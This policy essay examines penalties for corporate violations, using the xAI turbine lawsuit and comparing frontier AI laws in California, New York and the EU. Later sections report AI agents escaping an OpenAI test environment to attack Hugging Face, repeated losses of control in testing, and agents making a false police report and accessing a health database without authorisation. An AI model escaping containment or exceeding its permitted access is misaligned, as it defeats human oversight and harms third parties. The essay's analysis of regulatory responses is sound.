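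Some evidence suggests that large rewards encourage people to disclose information. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2010) found that employees exposed 41 percent of the frauds in health care, where False Claims Act rewards are often available, compared with 14 percent in other industries. Health care differs from those industries in other ways too, and the study did not measure whether rewards prevented fraud.

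Offering employees a share of the fine gives them a financial reason to report violations only if the fine is large. Suppose an employee would lose $5 million in future earnings by reporting a violation, has an even chance of receiving a reward, and would wait four years for it. At a discount rate of 10 percent, a 20 percent share of a $100 million fine is worth $6.8 million to the employee, which is more than the lost earnings. The same share of a $1 million fine is worth $68,000. Where fines are low, a government could set a minimum reward and pay it from a separate fund.

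Rewards can also attract weak or false tips, which take up investigators' time, and an employee might let a violation grow in the hope of a bigger payment. At an AI company, an employee might also take trade secrets or model weights as evidence. A regulator could reduce these problems by paying less to people who delayed reporting and by giving employees a secure way to report without copying the company's files.

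### Secret settlements and missing records

A company can also keep a violation quiet by paying victims for their silence. Shapira and Zingales propose a levy on settlements that include confidentiality clauses, with lower rates or exemptions when there is a good privacy reason. Defenders of secret settlements reply that the company still pays heavily, because a victim can demand extra for silence, and that everyone avoids a long trial. But a victim who doesn't know how many other people the company has harmed can't demand the full value of that silence. Shapira and Zingales add that evidence about one company's chemical can expose the dangers of similar chemicals made by others.

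Companies could still buy silence under a levy. If a company settles one claim for $10 million and secrecy saves it $100 million in further claims, a 50 percent levy on the settlement costs it only $5 million. For serious safety risks, it would be better to make unenforceable any clause that stops a person from talking to the regulator. The victim's name and the size of the payment could stay private.

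Companies can also destroy evidence. In the DuPont litigation, the company's leading expert on PFOA's toxicity destroyed his notes. The judge ordered DuPont to pay the plaintiffs' legal fees for this and ruled that the jury should assume the missing evidence was unfavourable to the company. Shapira and Zingales think this assumption mattered more than the fees. An AI regulator could similarly remove the benefit of deleting a bad result by treating a missing test record as a failed test, unless the developer could show that the loss was accidental.

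## A test case: xAI's gas turbines

xAI, the developer of the chatbot Grok, has powered data centres around Memphis, Tennessee, with gas turbines that had no air permits. The NAACP, an American civil rights organisation, is suing over the turbines in Southaven, Mississippi, just across the state line. It wants daily fines and an order to stop. xAI says the turbines never needed permits, and no court has yet decided whether the company broke the law. SpaceX bought xAI in February 2026 and has since renamed it SpaceXAI.

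### From Memphis to Southaven

xAI announced its first data centre, Colossus 1, in June 2024. Within a few months, people in Memphis found that 35 turbines without permits were powering it, according to the NAACP's *Notice of Intent to Sue for Violations of the Clean Air Act* (2026). An xAI affiliate applied in January 2025 for a permit covering 15 turbines, and in June the NAACP warned that it would sue. By the end of that summer the data centre was running on permitted turbines and on power from the Tennessee Valley Authority, the regional public utility. The permits had come roughly a year after the turbines.

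In July 2025 an xAI subsidiary, MZX Tech, bought land in Southaven, about a mile from xAI's second data centre, Colossus 2. It planned to build a permanent 1.2-gigawatt power plant there and accepted that the plant would need a permit. On 25 July an xAI executive told the Mississippi Department of Environmental Quality that the company would use portable turbines in the meantime, which xAI believed the rules allowed.

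The department agreed four days later, in a two-paragraph letter. It considered the turbines exempt because each would stay on a flatbed trailer, which made it "mobile", and would leave within twelve months, which made it "temporary". It also "implored" xAI to keep emissions down, citing the county's existing air problems. xAI had not yet told the department how many turbines it would bring. The first arrived on 1 August. That month, xAI's consultant reported three turbines and a plan for 16, then raised the planned number to 17 and later to 18. By December there were 27, with a combined capacity of 495 megawatts, enough to power about 400,000 homes.

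A new plant normally needs a major-source permit if it could emit 250 tons a year of a regulated pollutant. The NAACP's expert calculated that the 27 turbines could emit about 1,733 tons of nitrogen oxides a year at full output, more than twice the emissions of the next-largest industrial source in the Memphis area. Actual emissions are uncertain because, without a permit, nobody had to monitor them. The company's modelling predicts that the permanent plant, with more than twice the capacity, will emit about 425 tons a year, or roughly a tenth as much per megawatt.

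On 15 January 2026, EPA issued new emission standards for stationary gas turbines. The agency explained that a stationary turbine may be mounted on a trailer, as the law firm Greenberg Traurig notes in *DOJ Motion Raises Questions About Clean Air Act Citizen Suits*. Nearly two weeks later, a drone with a thermal camera filmed turbines running at Southaven. Earthjustice, one of the two legal groups representing the NAACP, includes the footage on its page *Illegal Pollution from Data Center Power Plants Shouldn’t Harm Our Communities*.

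### More turbines after each warning

The NAACP gave notice on 13 February 2026 that it intended to sue, filed the suit on 14 April, and asked for a preliminary injunction on 6 May. xAI kept adding turbines throughout this period.

| Date | Turbines without air permits | What happened around then |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 18 | The state had called them exempt in July |
| February 2026 | 27 | The NAACP gave notice |
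| Mid-April 2026 | 33 | The NAACP sued |
| Early May 2026 | 46 | The NAACP asked for an injunction |
| June 2026 | 57 to 59 | The Justice Department tried to end the suit |
| Peak | 69 | xAI agreed with the state to remove them |

The first three counts come from the NAACP's aerial and satellite photographs. The count of 46 comes from state emails described in Gizmodo's *xAI got sued over its gas turbines so it naturally added more*. For June, Bot Mutiny's *xAI Tells Court Military Uses Grok for Targeting* (2026) cites court filings for a count of 57, while Earthjustice's *Trump Administration Attempts Massive Power Grab in Defense of Musk’s Company, xAI* gives 59. The peak comes from The Daily Memphian's *SpaceXAI removes 11 controversial turbines from Southaven*.

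In March the state gave MZX Tech a permit for the permanent plant, but that permit covers a different set of turbines. In July xAI agreed with the state to remove all 69 temporary turbines as the permanent plant came online (Nguyen, 2026, *SpaceXAI to remove 69 temporary turbines at Southaven facility by 2027*). The removals were to run from August 2026 to July 2027 (Begeek, 2026, *SpaceXAI promet enfin de retirer ses turbines litigieuses d’ici 2027*).

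That schedule suits the company, since it can keep each turbine until it has a replacement. But the schedule is hard to reconcile with the state's original letter, which allowed each turbine less than twelve months. Under that limit, a turbine that arrived in July 2026 could stay almost until the end of the schedule, while the first ones were due to leave by August 2026.

### How a citizen suit works

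The Clean Air Act allows citizen suits against companies that exceed an emission limit or build without a required permit. To show that the turbines injure its members, the NAACP points to a nurse who lives less than a mile away, worries about her lungs, and wears earplugs at night because of the noise.

For some claims, plaintiffs must give the company, the state and EPA 60 days' notice before suing, so that the company has time to comply and the government has time to act. If EPA or the state brings its own case and pursues it diligently, that case can block the private one. The NAACP sued 60 days after its notice. By then, neither EPA nor the state had brought a case, and xAI had spent part of that time installing six more turbines.

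The court can order the company to stop, to pay civil penalties, or both. The penalties go to the US Treasury, not the NAACP. Plaintiffs can ask the court to make the company pay their legal costs, but only well-funded groups with a strong interest in the outcome are likely to sue.

Citizen suits matter most when a company expects agencies not to act against it. Suppose a company sees a 2 percent chance that an agency will penalise it and an independent 20 percent chance that a citizen suit will, for a total chance of 21.6 percent. If the government can cancel citizen suits at will, the chance could fall back to 2 percent, and the fine would have to be about eleven times as large to have the same effect.

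Mississippi had decided that no permits were necessary, so it had nothing to enforce, but it did act on a different matter at the same company. Daily Press' *SpaceXAI started Southaven data center construction without water permits, Mississippi alleges* (2026) reports that state officials learned at a meeting in July 2026 that MZX Tech had begun building on about 30 acres without the water-pollution permits it had applied for. Inspectors visited the next day and found unprotected storm drains. In August the state sent two notices of violation, each carrying a maximum penalty of $25,000 a day. So the Mississippi regulator isn't simply inactive, but it found this violation only because the company came in to talk about permits.

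Private plaintiffs also have to find their own evidence. The NAACP used public-records requests, satellite images and thermal cameras. These methods work well for house-sized machines, but they would not reveal whether a developer had skipped a safety test.

### The government asks the court to end the case

On 15 June the Justice Department asked to join the suit as a plaintiff and then to dismiss it. *The United States’ Motion for Intervention and Dismissal* (U.S. Department of Justice, 2026) argues that the Constitution gives the executive branch the power to enforce federal law or decline to enforce it. On this view, private plaintiffs have only a secondary role and can't pursue penalties owed to the Treasury if the government objects. The motion doesn't depend on the turbines being legal, and it argues that the judge should not review the government's reasons.

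The main reason the Justice Department gives is that the military uses Grok. In a declaration attached to the motion, the Department of War's chief AI officer described Grok as one of only four advanced proprietary models able to support national security work, and one of three suited to critical operations on classified networks. He credited Grok with helping US forces strike 2,000 targets in 96 hours. Mississippi also opposed the suit, warning of damage to its economy. EPA's administrator later backed the motion, according to the Society of Environmental Journalists' *EPA Joins DOJ's Legal Defense of Musk's xAI*.

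xAI filed its own motion to dismiss. It argued that its turbines were mobile and exempt, that the NAACP had no right to sue, and that citizen suits are unconstitutional. Other companies have made the constitutional argument before, and the Supreme Court declined to hear two such cases in 2025, according to Route Fifty's *Department of Justice sides with Elon Musk’s xAI in Southaven lawsuit* (2026).

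Judge Debra Brown rejected both attempts. On 19 October she ruled that the government could join the case but had no power under the Clean Air Act to dismiss it. The government had already appealed in September, treating her lack of a decision as a refusal. The Dispute Index's *DOJ's xAI dismissal power rejected in NAACP pollution suit* (2026) reports that she found the appeal premature and that the appeals court refused to pause the case.

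On 30 October she denied xAI's motion. Bot Mutiny's *xAI Loses Bid to Dismiss NAACP Turbine Lawsuit* (2026) quotes her conclusion that the turbines are not "mobile sources" under Mississippi's federally approved clean-air plan. She also held that citizen plaintiffs don't exercise the government's power, because they sue in their own name over harm to themselves. The statute's design also favours the NAACP, because Congress let the government block a citizen suit by bringing a serious case of its own. That condition would mean little if the government could block the suit without doing anything about the pollution.

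A penalty is still a long way off. The ruling on mobile sources removes xAI's main legal defence for now, but the judge hasn't ruled on liability and a higher court could disagree with her. On 23 October the government filed a new claim asking her to declare that the suit can't proceed over the government's objection (Bot Mutiny's *U.S. Moves to Block NAACP Suit Over xAI Grok Turbines*, 2026). She had scheduled a hearing on the injunction for 24 August, but no decision had emerged by mid-November.

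Meanwhile, the company has continued to expand. Elon Musk, who runs it, announced two more data centres at Southaven around the end of October (Harress, 2026, *Two more SpaceXAI data centers planned for Southaven*). In November, Mississippi's permit board upheld the permit for the permanent plant's 41 turbines (Illan Ireland, 2026, *Mississippi Permit Board Affirms Past Ruling Allowing SpaceX’s Turbines in Southaven*).

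The government has therefore helped xAI by delaying the case, even while losing. In May it told the judge that it might intervene, and she gave it until 15 June to decide. The argument over its power to dismiss the case then took another four months. An injunction is supposed to work faster than a fine, but almost six months passed between the NAACP's request for one and the ruling, which only let its case go ahead.

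### What xAI could owe

The Clean Air Act's maximum penalty is $124,426 a day for each violation, so the total depends on what the judge counts as a violation.

| How the judge counts | Maximum for one year |
|---|---|
| The whole plant as one violation | $45.4 million |
| One violation for each of the three sets of rules in the suit | $136 million |
| Each of the original 27 turbines as a separate violation | $1.23 billion |

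The last figure is 27 × $124,426 × 365. It assumes all 27 turbines were there for a full year, which they weren't, but it leaves out the 42 that came later. Counting each turbine from its arrival gives roughly 10,300 turbine-days between September 2025 and the end of July 2026, or $1.28 billion. If xAI then removes all 69 turbines at a steady rate over the next year, that adds about $1.6 billion.

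Counting a separate violation for each turbine is hard to reconcile with part of the NAACP's case, however. The 27 turbines could emit an average of 64 tons of nitrogen oxides each, well below the 250-ton threshold for a major source. They need a major-source permit mainly because together they form one plant, which suggests one violation a day for the whole plant. Mississippi separately requires construction permits for new stationary sources, even small ones, and that rule gives the NAACP a better argument for counting each turbine.

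Courts usually impose much less than the maximum. The Clean Air Act requires judges to consider the violation's seriousness, length and economic benefit, the company's size and record, and its good-faith efforts to comply. xAI would point to the state's letter as proof of good faith. EPA's usual measure of economic benefit would leave out most of the value of running a data centre early.

A citizen suit against ExxonMobil over its complex in Baytown, Texas, suggests how large a penalty xAI might face. The appeals court that heard the case also covers Mississippi. The plaintiffs sued in 2010 over thousands of days of violations, and the case ended in 2025 with a penalty of $14.25 million. If xAI had to pay the same amount in 15 years and could earn 10 percent a year until then, it would need to set aside only about $3.4 million today.

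xAI's planned data centre in Southaven, MACROHARDRR, is a $20 billion project. The $1.23 billion figure is about 6 percent of that, and the $45.4 million figure is 0.2 percent. In its October filing to investors, the company estimated that the water-permit penalties could reach $6.1 million, or 0.03 percent. A better comparison is with what the company gained by not waiting.

That gain is harder to estimate. MZX Tech applied for its permanent permit in August 2025 and received it 201 days later. Suppose that without the temporary turbines, xAI would have waited at least that long for the same power. Suppose also that Colossus 2 cost about $20 billion, like the data centre in Southaven, and that xAI needs a 10 percent annual return on it. Leaving the whole site idle for 201 days would then cost $1.1 billion. The 27 turbines could supply about half of the one gigawatt that Musk claimed for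 Colossus 2 in January 2026, so their share of that cost is about $550 million.

On those assumptions, a $45.4 million fine could not have deterred xAI even if the company had been certain to pay it. A $1.23 billion fine would have been enough if xAI put its chance of paying at 45 percent or more, assuming immediate payment, or 66 percent or more if it expected to pay four years later. These figures leave out the chips' loss of value as they aged and any lead over competitors, both of which would make the gain larger. But the gain would be smaller if xAI could have found some power elsewhere, and the local utility had discussed grid options with it in 2025.

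### A cost of speed, or trust in the state?

In the NAACP's view, xAI decided to build first and deal with the law later, running turbines without permits in Memphis and then doing much the same in Southaven. The NAACP's *Complaint* (2026) notes that xAI boasts on its website of construction "outpacing every estimate". In July 2025 an xAI manager said the company would be "copying and pasting" what it had done at Colossus 1. That remark is weaker evidence than it sounds because, according to the headline of the newspaper article that quoted it, the manager did not explain how the new site would get its power.

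The company's defenders can point to the order of events. It asked the state before installing anything and brought in the turbines after receiving a written answer. It told the state how many it had whenever officials asked, and it applied for a permit for the permanent plant within a month. It had also fitted the smaller turbines with catalysts that remove nitrogen oxides, and its consultant said in December that the nine newest turbines would not run until they had some form of emission control. A company that planned to ignore the rules and pay the penalties would have had little reason to do any of this.

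But the state's letter gave xAI less protection than it might seem. Mississippi's clean-air plan is enforceable under federal law, and the Justice Department's own motion quotes a ruling that EPA has the final authority. Under EPA's existing standards for gas turbines, a turbine could already be mounted on a vehicle for portability and still count as stationary. These machines were also not obviously mobile in the ordinary sense. Each weighs about 200,000 pounds and is more than 100 feet long, according to the plaintiffs, as reported in Bloomberg Government's *NAACP Asks Judge to Order Elon Musk’s xAI to Shut Down Gas* (2026).

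The defence also gets weaker with time. When the first 27 turbines arrived, xAI had the state's letter and nobody had formally challenged it. The other 42 arrived after EPA had explained its position on trailers, and most of those came after the NAACP had sued. By then the company knew it might lose, though it may still have expected to win.

The water permits are better evidence of a willingness to break rules for speed. MZX Tech had applied for them, so it presumably knew it needed them, and there is no sign the state had told it to go ahead. The state's account is still an allegation, and the company says it is cooperating and discussing a settlement. One contractor starting too early could also explain the alleged violation.

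The two readings are compatible. A company in a hurry has good reason to look for an official who will approve its plan, because approval reduces both the chance of a penalty and its likely size. A letter like Mississippi's can do this at almost no cost, even if the company doubts that the letter is right. Only internal documents could show whether anyone at xAI had such doubts. The NAACP may be able to obtain those documents if the case continues, as the plaintiffs suing DuPont did.

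The turbine case suggests that a threat of a penalty this uncertain and slow doesn't stop a developer from expanding. The public evidence doesn't prove that xAI was absorbing a penalty, because it has not paid one for the turbines and may have believed that it wasn't breaking the law.

### When the government needs the company

Grok's military role is a reason not to switch off its power, but a much weaker reason not to fine xAI, which could pay even $1.23 billion without turning off any chips. The Justice Department nevertheless asked the judge to dismiss the whole suit, including the penalties that would have gone to the government. Its security argument mostly doesn't apply to penalties, though its constitutional argument does.

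The argument against a shutdown depends on how much of the power the military needs. According to the declaration, limits on energy or computing would harm the military's tools, but the passages quoted in the motion don't show how much of Colossus 2 those tools use. xAI also uses the data centre to train Grok and serve the public. If the military needed a tenth of the capacity, a judge could let xAI run enough turbines for that and stop the rest. The judge could also let the turbines run on condition that xAI fitted the missing pollution controls. When the NAACP asked for the injunction, only the 14 smallest of the 33 turbines had what its expert considered appropriate controls.

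A judge may still defer to the military, as the Supreme Court did in the navy sonar case, and few judges would want to second-guess an officer during a war. xAI took advantage of this in October, when it told the appeals court that the military was relying on Grok for targeting in "an ongoing military conflict".

If the government had ten equally good models on its classified networks, losing one for six months would be an inconvenience, but with only three, it could be a serious problem. A developer that becomes hard to replace therefore gains some protection against orders to stop, in addition to contract revenue. There is no evidence that xAI sought military work for this reason, but it would benefit from the protection either way.

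Being useful to the government doesn't always protect a developer, though. In June, three days before the Justice Department moved to protect xAI's power supply, the Commerce Department forced Anthropic to take its newest models offline. The decisions came from different departments and concerned different risks, so they don't prove favouritism. But a developer would learn more about its own chance of being shut down from these two decisions than from the maximum penalty in the Clean Air Act.

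## What frontier AI laws can do to a developer that breaks them

xAI's turbines come under the Clean Air Act, where the maximum penalty for a single violation passes $1 million on the ninth day. California's law on frontier AI models stops at $1 million per violation and sets no daily rate, and New York's maximum is only slightly higher. The European Union has gone much further. It can fine a developer a share of its worldwide revenue and take a model off the market.

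### California's SB 53

The California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), known as SB 53, took effect in January 2026 and is mainly a disclosure law. A frontier developer with revenue above $500 million a year must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. It must also publish a report with each new frontier model and tell the state about serious incidents. A risk counts as catastrophic if a model could foreseeably contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion of damage.

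According to *California Enacts AI Safety Transparency Regulation* (2025), a summary by the law firm MoFo, a developer can be fined for failing to publish or send a required document, making a statement the law forbids, failing to report an incident, or departing from its own framework. The amount depends on how severe the violation is. Only the state's Attorney General can sue for the fine, and the act gives the Attorney General no express power to halt a release.

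Employees who suffer retaliation for reporting a danger can also sue. But they can win only an injunction and their legal fees, according to Regulatory Oversight's *California Charts the Frontier With First Law Setting Reporting and Compliance Requirements* (2025). They get no share of any fine, so the law offers little to someone who may be giving up a career by reporting.

Under California's SB 53, a developer has 15 days to report a critical safety incident after discovering it, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. The law's definition of an incident didn't cover the first big one, in July 2026, when AI agents (models that carry out tasks by themselves) escaped from a test environment at OpenAI and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. FPF's *California’s SB 53* explains that a loss of control counts only if it results in injury or major property damage. The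 attack triggered none of the law's duties, as Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*. OpenAI disclosed it anyway, and later asked the state to extend the law to models still in training. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the law, thinks leaving such cases out was a mistake, according to Pho (2026) in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*. Because the law didn't cover the attack, the expected penalty was zero, and raising the maximum penalty wouldn't have changed that.

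Outsiders can detect some violations from what a company publishes. In September 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had not published risk assessments it had promised for its latest models, including for loss of control. Forlini (2026) reported the claim, which is untested, in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*. If a court agreed, each missing assessment might cost OpenAI up to $1 million. A false account of an internal test would be much harder to detect. California has created a voluntary system of independent auditors, but as Moses (2026) points out in *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*, nothing requires a developer to use one, and no law sets a standard that a frontier model must meet before release.

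### New York's RAISE Act

New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would soon rewrite it. She signed the amendments on 27 March 2026. They take effect on 1 January 2027 and give the Department of Financial Services, which supervises the state's banks and insurers, broad power to write and enforce rules, according to DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

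New York's amendments to the RAISE Act cut the maximum fines to a tenth of their earlier level: $1 million instead of $10 million for a first violation, and $3 million instead of $30 million for any later one. They also adopted California's $500 million revenue threshold, as MoFo's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* describes. Developers must report incidents within 72 hours, much sooner than California requires in most cases. However, MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* notes that the final act omits the outside audits and whistleblower protections in earlier drafts.

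The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed in 2025 let the Attorney General ask a court for an injunction as well as a fine. It is unclear whether that clause survived the later rewrite. It may not matter much, because a much older New York statute already lets the Attorney General seek an injunction against a business that breaks the law repeatedly. That statute might not cover a developer that broke the RAISE Act only once.

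Illinois has since enacted its own frontier AI law, also built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports (AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares the three laws). All of these laws face a threat from a US Justice Department task force that challenges state AI laws, and Moses lists California's among its targets. A developer that expects a challenge to succeed will think it less likely that it will ever pay a state fine.

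### The EU's powers over models

The EU's AI Act has applied to general-purpose AI models since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce those rules since 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the act's rules on high-risk uses such as hiring, but its powers over general-purpose models began on schedule. It can now evaluate models, restrict access to them, and fine a provider up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*).

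The Commission's AI Office normally starts by asking a company for documents. If the answers are inadequate, it can demand access to the model and evaluate it, or appoint experts to do so. It can then require the company to fix the problem, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Ignoring any of these demands is a separate offence with the same 3 percent maximum, so a company can't save money by refusing an inspection and paying a smaller fine for obstruction.

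The office sent its first formal requests on 24 August, three weeks after it gained the power to do so, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Companies whose models pose "systemic risk", the act's term for the most capable ones, had to answer extra questions. The office also opened channels for complaints, for whistleblowers, and for businesses that build on other companies' models. More than 30 providers received requests about safety or copyright, according to TIC's en la Web's *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (2026).

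Some of the questions concerned the agents that escaped over the summer. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) treated this as the first test of the rules. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), which summarizes that report, says both companies had volunteered documents that the office found insufficient. Legal experts disagree about whether the act applies, presumably because most of its duties concern models on the European market and some of these agents ran on experimental models.

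A Commission spokesman said in September that the EU could restrict, withdraw or recall models "in extreme cases" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). By early December it had announced no fine or recall. The American government's withdrawal of Anthropic's models in June was far quicker, but it involved almost none of the procedure that the AI Act requires.

The European Commission may collect AI Act fines sooner than Ireland collects its privacy fines, nearly all of which remain unpaid while companies appeal. An appeal to the EU courts doesn't automatically suspend a Commission decision. In competition cases, a company that appeals normally has to pay provisionally or provide a bank guarantee. If the Commission requires the same under the AI Act, a developer will gain much less from a long appeal.

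| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act, from 2027) | EU (AI Act) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| What counts as one violation | A missing document, forbidden statement, unreported incident or breach of the company's own framework | A breach of similar duties | A breach of the rules for general-purpose models, a bad answer to a request, refused access or an ignored order |
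| How violations come to light | Company reports, employees and the public | Company reports and whatever the regulator's rules require | Information requests, evaluations, complaints and whistleblowers |
| Speed | Incident reports in 15 days, or 24 hours in an emergency; a fine needs a lawsuit | Incident reports in 72 hours | The Commission decides after hearing the company, which can appeal |
| Power to stop an activity | None in the act | Unclear in the act; an older statute covers repeated violations | Restriction, withdrawal or recall |
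| Personal liability | None; the company pays | None; the company pays | None; the company pays |
| Who may enforce | Attorney General; employees can sue over retaliation | Attorney General and the Department of Financial Services | The Commission |

None of the three laws imposes personal penalties on executives. An executive who lied to a federal agency could be prosecuted under general criminal law, but the reports these laws require go to state or EU officials instead.

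### The maximums beside developers' revenue

For the smallest company that SB 53 treats as a large developer, $1 million is 0.2 percent of a year's revenue. The leading developers are much bigger. OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, wrote in January 2026 that the company's annualised revenue had passed $20 billion in 2025. At that rate OpenAI takes in $1 million every 26 minutes, and New York's $3 million in about 80 minutes. Alphabet, which owns Google, reported revenue of just over $400 billion for 2025, or $1 million about every 80 seconds.

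The EU's 3 percent fine equals eleven days' revenue for any company with turnover above €500 million. (Below that, the €15 million figure is higher.) It would be about $600 million for OpenAI at its 2025 revenue rate, and $12 billion for Alphabet. But the act uses turnover from the preceding financial year, which favours fast-growing companies. If a developer's revenue has tripled since then, a 3 percent fine is only 1 percent of its current revenue.

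In the earlier example, deterring a violation worth $100 million took a fine of about $586 million, because the penalty was uncertain and late. The EU's maximum fine for a company with $20 billion in turnover would be just large enough. California would have to prove 586 separate violations. If the violation gave the developer a lead over its rivals worth $1 billion, the EU's maximum would be too small even if payment were certain and immediate. The Commission would then have to rely on its power to withdraw the model.

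### SB 1047 and the cost of training

In 2024, the California Legislature passed a much stronger bill, the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (SB 1047), but it did not become law. It covered models that cost more than $100 million in computing to train. Before training one, a developer would have had to write a safety and security protocol and make sure it could shut the model down completely. The developer would also have had to keep an unredacted copy of the protocol for as long as the model was available plus five years, and show it to the Attorney General.

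If a violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, the bill allowed a fine of up to 10 percent of the cost of the computing used to train the model, valued at average cloud prices, and up to 30 percent for later violations. For the cheapest models the bill covered, those limits were $10 million and $30 million, the amounts New York's legislature later adopted and then cut. For a model trained with $1 billion of computing, they would have been $100 million and $300 million.

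Training cost has some advantages over revenue as a base for fines. A start-up with an expensive model and no customers would still face a serious penalty, and a conglomerate's sales of unrelated products wouldn't increase its fine. But training cost is a poor guide to what a company gains from a violation. If a model cost $200 million to train and earns $5 billion a year, a 10 percent fine is $20 million, or about a day and a half of the model's revenue. The maximum fine would also shrink as developers learned to train equally dangerous models more cheaply.

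The fine's requirement that someone be harmed or in imminent danger may have mattered more than its percentages. A developer that skipped a required step without causing harm or imminent danger would not have owed the fine, although the Attorney General could still have asked a court for an injunction. SB 53 penalizes the omission itself, but by no more than $1 million. Neither approach does much to deter a rich developer from skipping a test.

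Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, objecting that it singled out models by their cost and size rather than by how risky their uses were. He signed SB 53 a year later. In November 2026, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* recommended an emergency shutdown power after all.

### California sues OpenAI under older laws

The largest enforcement case against a frontier developer so far relies on general business law. On 16 November 2026, California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* brings one claim under the Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and another alleging that OpenAI's testing is a public nuisance, meaning conduct that interferes with rights the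 whole community shares.

According to the complaint, OpenAI removes safeguards from its models while training and testing them, and had assured the public that it did this in secure, closely monitored environments. In the weeks before the attack, it allegedly ignored or missed signs that agents had already escaped. The attack lasted about two and a half days, and OpenAI says it learned that it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it days later. The complaint also accuses the company of answering subpoenas mostly with public information, blog posts and redacted messages.

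OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem every major AI lab has identified, and that it has strengthened its safeguards and published detailed reports since the attack. At least eight states were already suing the company over harm its chatbot had allegedly done to users, according to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026). No court has yet ruled on Bonta's claims.

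Bonta wants a court to order OpenAI to stop the practices and hand over any profit it made from them. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that he is also seeking restitution and $2,500 per violation from each of two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and the company it controls. SB 53's maximum is 400 times higher, but the total here could be far larger or far smaller than that maximum, depending on what the court counts as a violation. OpenAI has told investigators that it lost control of agents during tests more than 80 times. If the court counted 80 violations, the two defendants together would owe at most $400,000. If it counted each time a customer read a misleading promise about safety, and there were a million such readings, each defendant could owe $2.5 billion.

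California courts have counted each communication as a separate violation before. In 2022 an appeals court upheld $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of pelvic implants, at $1,250 per communication. That makes older consumer law a bigger financial threat to a developer than SB 53, at least when the company has made specific promises to the public. A developer that made no promises would be harder to penalize this way.

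Handing over profits would deter less than it seems, because the amount isn't increased to account for the chance of escaping detection. It would also be hard to calculate how much OpenAI earned by testing its models in a badly sealed environment, since the main benefit was probably saved time. The requested orders could matter more, because tighter controls on testing would slow the development of every later model.

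Private groups can also sue under the Unfair Competition Law. Four days before Bonta's suit, Public Citizen and three other advocacy groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX. The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) cites other incidents with autonomous agents, including a false report to the Philadelphia police and unauthorised access to an Australian government health database. The groups want the court to halt further development, according to LAist's *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026). Private plaintiffs can't collect civil penalties under this law, and they have to show that they lost money or property themselves. Even if the groups can show this, few judges would halt a whole industry's development under such a general statute.

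### The Federal Trade Commission

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer-protection agency, is also investigating. CBS News reported in October 2026 that the agency had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI, reportedly for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy. Later that month, Axios reported that the FTC had demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives. The investigation is at an early stage, and the agency has not accused either company of breaking the law.

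The FTC generally can't fine a company for a first deceptive practice. It first has to obtain an order, often through a settlement, and a company that breaks the order can owe up to $53,088 per violation. Facebook accepted such an order on privacy in 2012. In 2019 it agreed to pay $5 billion for breaking that order, about 9 percent of its revenue the year before and three times the share that the EU's AI Act allows. The FTC can therefore eventually impose a penalty large enough to matter to a rich firm, but Facebook's came seven years after the order. A developer that needs to mislead the public only once, about a single launch, may never reach the stage where the FTC can fine it.

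### The case for modest fines

Defenders of low maximum penalties can point out that the American laws mostly punish missing or inaccurate documents. A late report doesn't by itself make a model dangerous, and courts dislike penalties that look out of proportion to the offence. The science is also unsettled, and *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) warns that governments that act too soon may lock in rules that don't work, while those that wait leave the public exposed. On this view, SB 53 is a way to collect evidence for better laws later. It lets developers, which have most of the expertise, choose their own safety practices, but makes them explain their reasoning. Ziosi doesn't think SB 53 should be the final law on the subject.

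Unsettled science is a good reason not to impose huge fines on a developer whose safety judgement turns out to be wrong. It is a weaker reason for leniency when a developer hides an incident or invents a test result, because neither involves disputed science. SB 53 caps fines at $1 million in all three cases.

Larger fines could make developers' commitments vaguer under SB 53, because each developer writes its own framework and owes a fine if it departs from it. If the fine were $1 billion, a developer's lawyers would remove every specific promise they could. The Midas Project could make its allegation against OpenAI only because the company had committed to publishing risk assessments, and a heavier penalty might have led OpenAI to commit to something vaguer. A legislature could prevent this by writing the framework's minimum contents into the law, but it would then have to know what to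 require.

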